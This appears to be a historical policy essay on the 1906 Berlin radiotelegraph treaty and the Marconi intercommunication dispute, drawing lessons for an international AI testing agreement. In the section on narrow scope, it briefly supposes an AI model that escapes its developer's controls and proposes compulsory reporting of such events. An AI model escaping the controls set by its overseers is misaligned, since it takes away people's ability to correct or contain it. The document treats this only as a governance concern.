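In the debate, Babington Smith argued for exemptions. He said a powerful long-range station would waste its time on ships 40 kilometres away. Busy stretches of coast might also need to divide traffic between several stations, for example by radio system. He also pointed to a new transmitter by the Danish engineer Poulsen, who had recently lectured to the delegates. Poulsen said neighbouring stations could receive different messages at the same time on wavelengths only 3 or 4 per cent apart. They would lose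 that advantage if they had to accept signals from less precisely tuned sets. Babington Smith warned governments against stifling radio with overly tight rules while it was still in its infancy.

Sydow answered that inventors could experiment at special stations outside the public service. He doubted that a general exemption was necessary when only a few countries wanted one, and suggested putting their reservations in a separate protocol. Babington Smith had already said that Britain would not sign without the exemption.

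Both sides got much of what they wanted. Britain lost the vote on the wording of Article 3, which the conference adopted without the British amendment, but the final protocol let governments exempt some stations if they opened others to everyone. Howeth presents this exemption as a concession made after a British defeat, but Britain had asked for it at the start. Stoyanovitch's question received the same answer as in the postal dispute.

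### Eight systems in one navy

Much of the resistance to intercommunication had rested on the technical claim that equipment from different makers could not work together reliably. In 1903, Solari argued that receivers differed too much in sensitivity and tuning. The Germans replied that stations on their coasts using different systems had exchanged private telegrams over more than 200 kilometres.

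The American declaration of 8 October 1906 added evidence on a larger scale. The US Navy was using eight different systems at its coastal stations and on its ships, and after three years it was satisfied with the results. Combining parts from several systems had worked better than using any one system alone. Some neighbouring stations with different systems worked without interruption, while others that shared a system disturbed each other. If that was right, buying everything from one maker did not prevent interference.

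The declaration did not name the eight systems or give failure rates, although Howeth says that the delegation took a mass of statistics to Berlin. Marconi's sets may not have been among the eight. Waterbury lists six French, German, British and American systems that the Navy had bought for comparison by 1903, and adds that the Marconi Company refused to compete. The Navy's experience might therefore have shown only that Marconi's rivals could work with one another. Other evidence suggested that Marconi's sets could work with a rival's. In Waterbury's version of the *Deutschland* incident, which he places off the Isle of Wight, the Marconi station communicated with the liner at first and stopped only when it learned whose equipment was aboard.

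The Navy's trials also showed how much results could depend on where a test took place. The German Slaby-Arco set, the best in the comparison, had a range of 125 sea miles in the Baltic but only 81 off the United States. A government that relied on the maker's home trials would have badly overestimated the range it could expect in its own waters.

By late October, the British were arguing mainly from congestion and future inventions. Babington Smith still said that general intercommunication was unproven, but he no longer argued from incompatibility. Sydow conceded that two stations might occasionally face a technical barrier that nobody could overcome, and said that Article 3 did not apply to such cases.

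### The surtax

Britain also tried to soften the duty by letting stations charge extra for handling messages from ships with a different system. Lamb had proposed this in 1903, with a surcharge of up to 50 per cent of the normal rate. Babington Smith revived the idea on 5 October 1906 and limited it to four years. He argued that radio was a luxury and that its users could afford a supplement.

Howeth calls this a plan to make everyone help pay Britain's debts to Marconi, and says it came after the British defeat on Article 3. The date is wrong, since the proposal came up almost three weeks before the Article 3 debate. The description is also not quite fair, because stations of every system could have charged the surtax, including German stations dealing with Marconi ships.

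The company with the larger network would have kept an advantage. In the invented example from the previous section, Marconi runs 70 of 100 coastal stations. Suppose that ships use all the stations equally, that the normal coast charge is 100 and that the surtax is 50. A Marconi ship pays the surtax at 30 stations, for an average charge of 115, while a rival's ship pays it at 70 stations, for an average of 135. Rivals' customers could reach every station, but their messages would cost about 17 per cent more on average.

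The surtax was well designed as compensation for free-riding. Any company with a larger share of the stations than of the ships would have made a net gain, because it was carrying more of its rivals' traffic than they carried of its own. Bordelongue had objected in 1903 that governments had no business protecting one kind of apparatus, and that the public would pay. Howeth reports that the 1906 conference rejected the surtax overwhelmingly, and that the British delegation lost much of its following as a result.

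### Ship to ship

The German draft covered only messages between ship and shore. On 25 October the American ambassador, Charlemagne Tower, asked the conference to require ships to answer one another as well. He told the delegates about the *Lebanon*, an American vessel sent to find a derelict endangering Atlantic shipping. The *Lebanon* had radioed the liner *Vaderland* to ask whether she had seen the wreck. The *Vaderland* refused to answer because she was not allowed to communicate with ships without Marconi sets.

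According to Howeth, the chief British delegate told the Americans that his delegation "would fight us tooth and nail". The Italians said openly that they favoured the proposal but that their contract prevented them from supporting it. Howeth adds that the Americans stood alone for a time. A Belgian delegate had raised the subject before them, suggesting on 4 October that the treaty cover traffic between ships, but had dropped the idea after a German objection. The Americans' isolation was also short, because on the day Tower spoke, Germany's Sydow expressed strong sympathy and offered a narrower rule, under which ships would exchange messages about navigation free of charge.

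Britain then offered to accept the duty for messages about saving life and property. Germany repeated its offer on navigation and proposed that the conference express a hope that the next one would adopt the full American rule. The Americans rejected both compromises and were prepared to lose the vote. On 31 October a majority approved their proposal as a separate agreement, which left states free to join the main treaty without it. Howeth's lists add up to 20 countries in favour.

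### Why the United States could lead

Howeth attributes the American success to the delegation's independence. The US government ran no public telegraph service and had no contract with Marconi, so it had no revenue or agreement to protect. Most European governments controlled their telegraphs, and Britain and Italy also had obligations to Marconi. Germany had no such obligations, but Telefunken stood to benefit from almost everything Germany proposed.

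The Americans had their own interests, but they were easier to believe than Germany. Their Navy feared a British monopoly and had bought equipment from Marconi's competitors, and American makers such as De Forest would gain from open coastal stations. Howeth reports that the Kaiser told the American delegation the United States had saved the conference from failure, but this was a compliment from a host who had got most of what he wanted. The minutes give much of the credit to France, which helped postpone the vote on Article 3 and repeatedly sought terms Britain could accept.

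France also helped to defeat a German proposal for sanctions. Article 17 of the draft would have made members refuse licences to private companies that broke the treaty's rules in non-member countries. Bordelongue had supported the idea in 1903, when the Marconi Company was threatening to boycott its rivals. He now argued that, since Britain had accepted the principle, the conference would be adopting the boycott it had condemned and might discourage other states from joining. The article failed by 13 votes to 12.

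### Who could call such a conference on AI

Germany's role in 1903 shows that a convener does not have to be neutral, but it does need a draft, a reason to persist and enough influence to make others attend. Finland and Norway led an international call on AI in September 2026. Unlike Germany in 1903, neither is home to a leading developer, so nobody can easily accuse them of promoting a national champion, but they also have little direct power over the companies concerned.

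Britain has more influence, and it plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", the UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks come closest to an evaluation standard, but agreeing in principle to checks does not settle how to run them.

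This nearly reverses the role Britain had in Berlin. It was then the dominant company's home government, and it changed its own law before accepting an international rule. In December 2026, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. The risk of that order, as Lamb's speech in 1903 makes plain, is that a government without powers over its own companies can promise very little at a conference.

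### Whose tests other governments would believe

The US Navy was a useful witness because it owned radio sets, used them every day and did not sell them. Government AI institutes have nothing to sell either, but they depend on developers for access to most frontier models. They come closest to the Navy's position when developers publish a model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because an institute can then copy the model and test it for as long as it likes.

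Governments might not accept results from a single international laboratory. When the 1906 conference discussed an international radio bureau, Bordelongue asked which government would hand over its devices for the bureau to test, and what value anyone would give to results that were suspect from the start. The delegates limited the bureau to administrative work. A frontier model is far more sensitive than a spark transmitter, so the objection would probably be stronger now. Joint exercises like the one by Korea and Singapore may be easier to accept, because each country can run the agreed test itself and compare results.

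Cardarelli's 300-kilometre threshold shows that a demanding requirement in a standard can look neutral and still exclude nearly everyone. If an AI standard required months of testing by large specialist teams, for example, the richest developers could meet it but smaller ones might be excluded, whether or not their models were more dangerous.

### Outvoting two countries

The leading developers of frontier AI are in the United States and China. If 27 countries voted 25 to 2 for a testing standard, with those two opposed, the standard would not bind those developers. In 1906, by contrast, the majority included Germany, France, Russia and the United States, which had long coasts, busy ports and their own equipment makers. Marconi's customers wanted to reach stations on those coasts, so the company could not easily ignore those governments' decisions.

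A majority of countries that agreed on AI testing would have some power of the same kind, because they could require it for any model sold or used on their territory. This would affect released products much more than a model that a company keeps for its own research, which needs no foreign customers and may be the company's most capable.

Intercommunication also gave the challengers access to Marconi's stations, so Germany had good reason to fight for it. A duty to test AI systems, by contrast, burdens the challenger as well as the leader. Neither Washington nor Beijing could expect a vote for such a duty to help its own companies much, unless it believed that the rule would slow the other side more or prevent an accident that would hurt both.

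The G20 includes both countries, which makes it a better place to try than a meeting limited to willing governments. But it works by consensus, so Britain could not outvote either of them. Britain would have to find out early, as Sydow did with the British in 1906, which exemption each government needs before it will sign.

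## What the 1906 treaty required and where it gave way

The Berlin delegates signed four texts on 3 November 1906: a Convention of 23 articles, a Supplementary Agreement of three, a Final Protocol of seven and Service Regulations of 42. The US Department of the Navy's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907) prints them in French and English. The main duty is in one sentence of the Convention. Most of the exceptions to it are in the Final Protocol, and the Supplementary Agreement contains the one rule that several governments refused to sign.

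### The stations and the duty

Article 1 limited the treaty to stations that handled public messages between the coast and ships at sea. Each government had to apply the rules to its own stations and impose them on the private companies it authorised. The rules also covered private sets on ships, even those that took no public messages. The treaty did not cover wireless links between two points on land or any service across the Atlantic.

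Ship-to-shore radio was a small field in 1906, but it was where governments most needed each other. A German liner off Cornwall could reach only British stations, whereas a government could set up a wireless link between two of its own towns without anyone else's consent.

In the translation Howeth reprints, Article 3 required coastal and ship stations to exchange messages "without distinction of the wireless telegraph system adopted by such stations". Article 4 let a station restrict its service, for example to one shipping line, as long as the reason was unrelated to the make of equipment. This left a fairly obvious loophole, because a station reserved for Cunard's ships could have given the shipping line as its reason and still served only Marconi sets, if those were the sets Cunard rented.

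Other rules made the duty harder to evade. The Regulations capped the charge at 60 centimes a word for the coastal station and 40 for the ship, so a company could not easily price its rivals' customers out. Ships generally had to send messages to the nearest coastal station, which made it harder for a company to steer traffic to its own stations. Governments also had to publish each station's system, wavelengths and any restrictions on whom it served.

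The 1906 treaty also had a gap in its wavelength rules. A coastal station could work on either 300 or 600 metres, and ships had to call it on its own wavelength, but ships were only required to be able to use 300. A ship that could transmit only on 300 metres therefore complied with the rules but could not properly call a 600-metre station. The London treaty of 1912, printed in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1913), required both coastal stations and ships to be able to use both wavelengths, with an exception for small ships.

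### Distress calls

Article 9 required stations to give absolute priority to distress calls from ships, and Article 15 extended this requirement to stations the treaty did not otherwise cover. Under the Regulations, a ship in trouble repeated the signal now known as SOS, and every station that heard it had to stop its other traffic. If the ship named a station, only that station had to answer; otherwise, every station that heard the call had to answer.

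The treaty therefore applied narrowly to ordinary business but almost universally to emergencies. The distress rule required very little change from the Marconi Company, because its operators already made an exception for emergencies.

### Two layers of rules

Article 11 gave the Regulations the same legal force as the Convention but a simpler revision procedure. Changing the Convention required a conference of diplomats with full powers, while an administrative conference could change the Regulations. Both kinds of change needed the parties' "common consent". On paper, the simpler procedure made it easier to convene a conference to revise the Regulations, but one government could still block the revision.

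The 1906 treaty's provision for separate administrative conferences went unused. ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)* lists no radio conference between the Berlin conference and the 1912 London conference. The London treaty dropped the separate administrative conferences and provided for a single kind of meeting, with power over both the convention and its regulations.

Article 12 contained the German plan for colonial votes and limited each government to six votes in total. By 1912 Britain, France, Germany, Russia and the United States had each reached that limit, giving them 30 votes between them. The extra votes included one for German Togo, one for the American Panama Canal Zone, and one for each of two stretches of Russia's Siberian coast.

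### Joining, leaving and breaking the rules

Under Article 16, any government could join by asking. Existing members had no vote on admission, and a new member was bound by every clause and gained every advantage of the treaty. Article 22 let a member leave on one year's notice without affecting the others.

The treaty also had a fixed starting date, 1 July 1908, and the Final Protocol made it valid for whichever states had ratified. It required no minimum number of ratifications, so no government could delay the start by refusing to ratify. It took effect 20 months after signature. By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*).

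Enforcement was weak. Article 19 required governments to take the necessary measures or merely to propose them to their legislatures. Article 18 allowed arbitration of disputes, but either government could refuse it. If both agreed, each would choose a neutral government as arbiter, and if the two arbiters disagreed, they would choose a third. If they could not agree on one, each arbiter would propose a candidate and the government that hosted the treaty's international bureau would draw lots.

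The Convention set no penalty for a state that broke it, but the Regulations provided penalties for ships. A government had to investigate breaches by the stations it authorised and could withdraw an operator's certificate or a ship's licence. If a foreign ship kept breaking the rules and complaints to its government had no effect, a country could give notice and tell its coastal stations to refuse that ship's messages. Either government could then insist on arbitration.

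The treaty had no matching measure against a coastal station that refused ships, although Germany had complained about such refusals in 1902. A government whose ships were refused could propose arbitration, but the other side could decline.

### Four ways out

The Final Protocol let a government exempt chosen coastal stations from Article 3 if it opened others in the same region that served everyone and met the public's needs. A government had to claim this right by 1 April 1908. It could decide "in its own judgement" which stations to exempt and how many, and it had the same freedom over the replacement stations. Eighteen of the 27 signatories declared at once that they would not use the right.

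The Supplementary Agreement, which 21 states signed, required ships to answer other ships. The rest could join it at any time, and a state could leave it on a year's notice and stay in the main treaty. These two choices divide the 27 signatories into the following groups.

| | Signed the Supplementary Agreement | Did not sign it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up the right to exempt coastal stations | 17 states, including Germany, Russia and the United States | Mexico |
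| Did not give up the right | Denmark, France, Spain, Turkey | Britain, Italy, Japan, Persia, Portugal |

Italy also declared that it could not ratify until its contracts with Marconi ran out, unless it could negotiate an earlier date with the company. Waterbury reported that the main contract ran for fourteen years from February 1903, which could have delayed ratification until 1917. The declaration set no final date and did not rule out renewing the contracts.

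The last exception was for equipment. Article 3 did not forbid a system that was unable to communicate with others, provided that the inability came from "the specific nature of such system" and not from devices adopted "for the sole purpose of preventing intercommunication". This addressed the British worry that a rigid duty would hold back inventions such as Poulsen's finely tuned transmitter. But because of the word "sole", a company that added a device partly to keep messages private and partly to shut out rivals could argue that it had not broken the rule. The treaty named nobody to decide such a case, so the dispute would have gone to voluntary arbitration.

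### Whether the concessions were worth it

Tower (1906), in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*, told Washington that the coastal exemption and the separate ship-to-ship agreement both existed so that Britain could sign without breaking its contracts with Marconi. Tower was reporting his own delegation's success, but later events support his account. Britain ratified the treaty on 30 June 1908, the day before it took effect, according to His Majesty's Stationery Office's *International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1909). That official edition omits the Supplementary Agreement and states in a footnote that Britain had not signed it. UK Parliament's *International Radiotelegraphic Convention*, a treaty record, also lists Italy, Japan and Mexico among the parties.

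The main objector was a party to the treaty from the day it took effect. The United States, the most principled supporter, had refused every compromise on ship-to-ship messages, but its Senate did not approve the treaty until April 1912, almost four years later.

The concessions weakened the treaty. Twenty-one of the 27 countries signed up to ship-to-ship intercommunication, but Britain, home to the company that the rule was aimed at, did not. On Pocock's figures for 1912, about two-thirds of the world's Marconi sets were in the British and German empires, presumably most of them in the British one. A British ship could lawfully go on ignoring a rival system's ordinary messages at sea, as the *Lebanon* had complained. The coastal exemption could have done even more damage. If Britain had exempted its best stations and opened feeble ones beside them, no other government could have forced it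 to do better.

Most of this was gone by 1912. The London treaty moved the ship-to-ship duty and the clause on systems unable to communicate into Article 3, and it dropped the coastal exemption and Italy's reservation. Britain, Italy, Japan, Persia and Portugal all signed. The *Titanic* had sunk less than twelve weeks earlier, so the design of the 1906 treaty does not fully explain these changes.

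Even so, the concessions look like a good bargain. They weakened the rule for about five years, mainly between ships, and without them Britain might well have stayed out and left its coastal stations under no duty. The 17 states in Berlin that wanted the full duty had it among themselves once they ratified. It also mattered that the concessions were exceptions to a rule whose wording stayed intact, because the London conference could then remove them without rewriting the rule. Cihon and colleagues describe a different kind of concession in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators cut back the legal obligations for every country so that the American president could join without the Senate, and the United States later left anyway.

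### A narrow scope for AI testing

In September 2026, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Many drafts and outlines of AI treaties already existed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed those published since 2023. It didn't compare them with the 1906 Berlin treaty, but several of them use similar mechanisms.

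Most of the proposals would regulate a model only if its training used more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The thresholds range from 10²¹ FLOP, in a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵, in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. This ten-thousandfold difference suggests a good deal of uncertainty about where the danger begins.

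Article 1 was easier to apply than a rule based on how much computation went into a model, because anyone could find out whether a station took public messages from ships, while an outsider cannot see how much computation was used. Some proposals would therefore require chip sellers and cloud companies to report to governments, and some add inspections of data centres.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that goes much further than the one signed in Berlin in 1906. It would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and its members would need to include the United States and China. National AI safety institutes would test models above a threshold during development, and governments would have to pause that work if the institutes judged a risk unacceptable.

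A first agreement modeled on the Berlin treaty would require far less. It might cover only models that a developer offers in another member country, and only two or three dangers that government institutes already test for, such as help with cyberattacks. The United States and China would find this easier to sign, but it would still leave out companies' in-house research models. Starting with a narrow agreement also depends on having time to widen it later. Governments took six years to widen the radio treaty, and in that time the number of ships with radio sets grew quickly but the sets did not become much more dangerous.

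Article 9 suggests a partial remedy, which is to make the emergency duty wider than the ordinary one. A developer whose model escaped its controls, or proved able to break widely used software, could be required to report this immediately, even if the testing rules did not cover the model. Scholefield and colleagues recommend compulsory reporting of harm caused by AI, though mainly to build support for a treaty.

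### Harder duties in an optional protocol

The published proposals closest to the Supplementary Agreement are framework conventions, treaties that set broad obligations first and add the details in later protocols, as the UN did for climate change. Villalobos and Maas recommend one for AI, and Cass-Beggs and others list nine possible protocols. Cihon and colleagues discuss a related idea for military AI, which is to have separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use so that powerful states could ratify at least some of them.

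Berlin's version had an advantage over a framework convention because the optional rule was finished and open for signature on the same day as the main treaty. Everyone could see which six governments had declined it, and any of them could accept it later without another negotiation. A framework convention can postpone the hard part indefinitely. Villalobos and Maas warn that such a convention may be too broad, and they advise listing the protocols at the start with a timetable for negotiating them.

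The main agreement on AI testing could require members to run the agreed tests and share the results. An optional protocol could also require its signatories to admit foreign testers, or to delay a model's release after a bad result. The Supplementary Agreement was useful to its signatories even without Britain, because their ships could exchange messages with one another, but an AI protocol without the United States and China would achieve much less.

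### Technical annexes

Several proposals would let technical rules change faster than the treaty. Miotti and Wasil's draft would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the computing threshold. Heim and Koessler argue for revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months. No conference of governments could revise rules that often, and Scholefield and colleagues would give the job to the safety institutes.

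Test methods suit an annex well. The main text could require a test of whether an agent leaks confidential information, and the annex could specify how to run it. The main text should probably promise tests and shared results but not safe models, since the UK AI Security Institute has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

Copying Article 11 would create two problems. Common consent would let any member veto changes to the annex, and a safety test that nobody can update will soon be too easy. Officials could also use the annex to weaken the treaty without amending its main text. If they raised the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP, most models might no longer be covered. A sensible division would let a majority of institutes make a test stricter or replace an outdated one, but leave any cut in the treaty's coverage to governments. The United States and China might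 refuse this arrangement because governments would lose some control over how burdensome the tests become.

### Exemptions with a substitute

A fairly natural counterpart to the rule for exempt coastal stations would let a government keep foreign testers away from a sensitive model if its own institute ran the agreed test and shared the result. Something like this may be unavoidable. Ziosi and others, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdiction, and would then have to accept one another's results.

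The 1906 treaty was weak because it let each government judge its own replacement stations, and a foreign government would find a test score even harder to check than a radio service. As a partial check, both institutes could first run the test on the same openly available model. If their scores differed widely, neither should trust the other's score on a secret model.

A delay like Italy's could also help a government whose existing contracts with developers conflict with the new duties. The delay should end on a fixed date, because if it lasts as long as a contract, both parties have a reason to renew the contract.

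### Consequences for breaking the rules

Trager and others propose that an international organisation certify that states comply with its standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This requirement is much harsher than anything in the Berlin texts, and closer to the sanctions article that the conference rejected by one vote.

The Regulations suggest a milder sanction, aimed at the offender. After repeated breaches and due notice, other members could refuse a particular AI model, as coastal stations could refuse a particular ship. Its developer would lose sales, but the rest of its country's industry would not. This depends on someone detecting the breaches. In radio, the ship that got no answer detected the breach. For AI, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier development can be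 constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

None of the proposals Scholefield and colleagues describe has a counterpart to Berlin's clause on systems unable to communicate. An AI agreement would need one, because developers will sometimes have a good reason for not running a test. Suppose an institute wants to read the reasoning a model writes as it works, and the developer replies that this is impossible. That is true if the model produces no readable reasoning, but if the developer is hiding the reasoning from outsiders, it is refusing to comply.

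The Berlin treaty's "sole purpose" wording would allow most refusals, because hiding a model's reasoning also protects trade secrets. It would be better for the agreement to treat an obstacle as a refusal if the developer could remove it by changing a setting, a contract or a company policy. Useful evidence would include whether the developer runs a similar test in-house and whether other companies manage it with similar models.

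A real inability to comply should have different consequences in AI than it did in radio. When a ship's radio set could not talk to other systems, its owner bore most of the harm, because the ship was cut off from those systems' stations. If nobody can test an AI model, its developer may lose nothing while other people bear the risk. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, although they accept that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions. Under a rule like theirs, a developer that truly could not run a test would have to offer other evidence before going ahead.

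## Licences, compensation and patent deals between the companies

The Berlin treaty bound governments, which then had to impose its rules on the companies they authorised. This worked only where a company needed authorisation. The Marconi Company was still operating without a licence in 1903, but Parliament made licences compulsory in 1904.

### What a licence could do

The Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 required anyone setting up a station in the United Kingdom to have a licence from the Post Office. Bruton (2012), in *Beyond Marconi*, calls it the world's first wireless legislation. It took effect on 1 January 1905 and would have lapsed on 31 July 1906 if Parliament had not renewed it. Lord Stanley, the Postmaster-General, gave national security and the prevention of a monopoly as his main reasons for the Act. He feared that the state might have to buy out a private monopoly at great expense.

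The company feared nationalisation more than competition. In 1901 its manager, Cuthbert Hall, had written to Marconi that if the government took over wireless, "it meant that they would take over us".

The Post Office also had power over the company because it owned the telegraph lines on land. Haldane, the War Secretary, told the Commons that the company could not do business unless it could get its messages to London (Hansard, 1907). Hall saw that this power could also help the company. In March 1904 he told Marconi that the proposed fifteen-year licence for long-distance stations would be exclusive for only three years, but he thought the other twelve would be exclusive in practice, partly because the Post Office could always refuse to connect a competitor to the land lines.

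Most British colonies passed similar laws with no expiry date. The Colonial Office advised them to license a company only if it agreed to obey any convention that the government joined. By 1907 Newfoundland was the only colony that had granted a monopoly, which ran for ten years.

### The bargain of August 1904

The company needed a licence, and the Post Office wanted to be free to sign a treaty. The tenth clause of their August 1904 agreement, quoted in a Colonial Office file in the Public Record Office, dealt with both. If Britain joined a convention, the company would, in the United Kingdom and on British ships, exchange messages with ships and stations that used other equipment. It would also release the Admiralty, Lloyd's and its other customers from any contractual duty to refuse such messages. The company had therefore conditionally accepted intercommunication between ship and shore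 two years before the Berlin treaty.

In return, the company could for seven years collect an extra charge, up to the station's normal charge, on every message its British coastal stations exchanged with another system. It could also keep the details of its apparatus secret, and its patent rights were unaffected.

The Admiralty's contract of July 1903 promised Marconi compensation if the Navy exchanged commercial messages with ships that used other systems. That December, a committee of officials discussed extending the company's licence from three years to seven instead of paying this compensation. The committee reasoned that the company was first in the field and would gain more than any newcomer from a longer term.

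The company then argued that compulsory intercommunication would damage its patents. Its barristers advised that a court might not stop a competitor from using infringing apparatus if Marconi stations had regularly exchanged messages with it. The government's law officers agreed that this was a risk if the company exchanged messages voluntarily. They thought its patents would be safe if a licence compelled the exchange, provided that the company sued infringers without unreasonable delay. This advice answered the objection but also gave the company a reason to start suing infringers.

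### Who paid for the stations

Article 10 of the treaty partly addressed the company's complaint about free-riding. For each message, the coastal station kept one charge and the ship station kept another. Governments had to approve both charges, and the text printed by the US Department of the Navy bases them on "equitable remuneration for the wireless work". Governments could allow higher charges for stations that reached more than 800 kilometres or were unusually difficult to run.

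At the normal maximum of 60 centimes a word, a ten-word message earned the coastal station six francs, or just under five shillings at about 25 francs to the pound. If a station cost £100 a year to run (an invented figure), it would need about eight such messages a week to cover its costs. A busy station could therefore profit from its rivals' customers, while a quiet one might never cover its costs, even though it would make every passing ship safer.

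Payments under Article 10 covered work done, but they did not replace the premium Marconi could charge while competitors' ships had fewer stations to call. The extra charge in the 1904 agreement came closer to replacing that premium. Lykkebo found in *Kampen om inter-kommunikation* that the British state had to pay this charge if Marconi was not allowed to collect it from the ships.

This explains why Britain kept pressing other countries to accept a surtax. On 2 September 1904 J. C. Lamb of the Post Office wrote privately to the telegraph administrations of Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Portugal, asking whether they would support one. Most replies were evasive. The Danish director, Meyer, openly supported the surtax and asked Britain to help bring the planned international radio bureau to Copenhagen in return. Denmark had no public stations yet, so a surtax would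 have cost it little. Lamb declined the exchange, and the 1906 conference rejected the surtax.

The surcharge was probably worth little as income. The Spectator's *The Progress of Wireless Telegraphy* (1908) reports that the Post Office handled 1,140 messages to ships and 15,853 from ships in the latest official year. If ships with other systems had added a quarter more messages, each ten words long, the largest possible surcharge would have come to about £1,000 a year, compared with the company's capital of £750,000. On these assumptions, the company had more to lose from the end of its exclusive network than to gain from the surcharge.

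### A majority of one

Britain had signed the treaty in November 1906 but still had to ratify it. On 18 December Sir Edward Sassoon, the member for Hythe, asked the Commons for a select committee to examine the treaty first (Hansard, 1906). The government agreed. Three days later, officials set up a private committee, led by Babington Smith, the chief British delegate at Berlin, to choose official witnesses and coordinate their evidence. As a result, the Post Office, the Admiralty, the War Office and the Colonial Office all gave the select committee much the same advice.

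The committee heard witnesses from 19 March to 28 May 1907. Cuthbert Hall was hostile to the treaty and its supporters. Marconi also opposed ratification, but he was more conciliatory and contradicted some of Hall's evidence. The Marconi company had also lost an important ally, Lloyd's. Captain Inglefield, the new secretary of Lloyd's, said that the strict contract with the company was causing difficulties and that ratification was in Lloyd's interest.

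On 2 July the committee voted by five to four to approve a report in favour of ratification. The chairman, who would normally vote only to break a tie, and one other member did not vote. Four of the five votes in favour came from Liberals, whose party was in government. The fifth came from Sir Gilbert Parker, a Conservative, and if he had voted the other way the report would have failed. An early draft had recommended postponing ratification until the next conference, then planned for 1911.

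The vote was more evenly split than the testimony. Apart from the company's own people, only one witness, the member of Parliament Henniker Heaton, took its side. However, some of the other witnesses had their own interests because they worked for rival wireless companies.

On 30 July Sassoon tried again to stop ratification, arguing that a ship could simply carry two systems. Stephen Gwynn, who had voted against the report, said that the Marconi company had spent a very large part of its capital on building its organisation and that the treaty would hand the use of it to competitors. He wanted the government to license rival coastal stations and leave Marconi's alone. This was a serious alternative because the company said it would not object. But it would have duplicated stations along the same coasts, and ships with other equipment would have had to wait until somebody built the rival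 stations.

Haldane replied that the company had contracted itself out of any monopoly right in the tenth clause of the 1904 agreement. The Commons rejected Sassoon's motion, and Britain ratified the treaty the following June.

The select committee accepted that the company should receive compensation for three years after the treaty took effect. This probably restated the 1904 promise, since seven years from August 1904 ended in August 1911, about three years after the treaty's starting date of 1 July 1908.

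### The Post Office buys the stations

Hall left the company in March 1908. Marconi blamed him for the failure to stop the treaty, for the company's poor relations with governments and for its weak finances. Bruton doubts that Hall deserved all the blame, because his many letters had kept Marconi informed. Godfrey Isaacs, who became managing director in January 1910, was friendlier to the government and more willing to sue competitors over patents.

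By then the company had sold its British coastal stations. On 30 September 1909 the Postmaster-General, Sydney Buxton, told the Commons that the company would transfer all its stations for communication with ships and give up its rights under the 1904 agreement to licences and facilities for such stations (Hansard, 1909). A parliamentary return dates the Marconi contract to 29 September and a similar one with Lloyd's to 1 December (Hansard, 1909). The extra charge could therefore have applied for at most fifteen months before the sale.

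Two press reports in the newspaper archive Papers Past give the price as £15,000. *State "Wireless"*, a cable, says this also covered any improvements the company made over the next fourteen years. *Wireless Telegraphy* adds "(sic)" after the figure, perhaps because it seemed so low. The company kept its transatlantic stations at Poldhu in Cornwall and Clifden in Ireland.

The Spectator (1909) lists six Marconi stations, at Liverpool, the Lizard, Crookhaven, Rosslare, Caister and Niton, and a seventh at North Foreland that the company had run jointly with Lloyd's. It adds that the Post Office would probably reopen two stations the company had abandoned, at Withernsea and Holyhead. Public ownership largely settled the free-riding dispute in Britain, because the Post Office could keep a little-used station open for the sake of shipping and the company no longer had to pay for stations that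 its rivals' customers used.

### Marconi and Telefunken divide the market

The German dispute ended in a private agreement. Marconi's Belgian company, founded in 1901, had equipped German steamers and supplied their operators. According to an account on Radiomuseum, told from Telefunken's side, after a long, stubborn fight Telefunken founded a ship-radio company, Debeg, in 1911 and persuaded Marconi to give up German shipping.

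In return, Marconi himself became a director of a new company in which the German firms had merged their interests, according to *Wireless Rivalry Ends* (1911), a January article in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion. The article added that the company would control 150 stations on German ships, and that Marconi and German stations could now exchange messages both at sea and on shore. The claim about the shore is odd, because the Berlin treaty had required this since 1908, but the one about ships at sea is easier to believe, since Britain had not signed the Supplementary Agreement.

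In 1912 the two companies also ended their patent dispute and agreed to exchange patents worldwide on equal terms. Pocock writes that an agreement from about this time defined each company's sphere of interest and benefited Marconi. In the same year, a Marconi subsidiary took over several competitors and became the largest radio company in the United States.

The law was the main reason Britain's coastal stations opened to all ships. Marconi agreed that its stations would answer everyone because it needed a licence and access to the land lines, and an earlier treaty then brought that duty into force. For messages between ships, a private deal between Marconi and Telefunken seems to have come first, about eighteen months before the London treaty of 1912 made the duty general. The law probably still helped to produce the deal. Once coastal stations had to answer everyone, Marconi gained much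 less from refusing messages, and its patents became more important. Telefunken had patents too, so each company could obstruct the other in court, and a settlement suited both.

The result was an open network supplied by something close to a cartel. A captain could call any coastal station covered by the treaty, whoever had made his set, but a German shipowner had less choice of supplier than before. Sharing patents let both companies build better equipment, but there was no good technical reason to divide up the customers. The Berlin treaty did not prevent that division because its rules covered how stations treated messages, not how companies competed for sales.

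### The EU's hold on developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds companies directly. A developer needs no licence to release a general-purpose model, but must meet the Act's conditions to offer it in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

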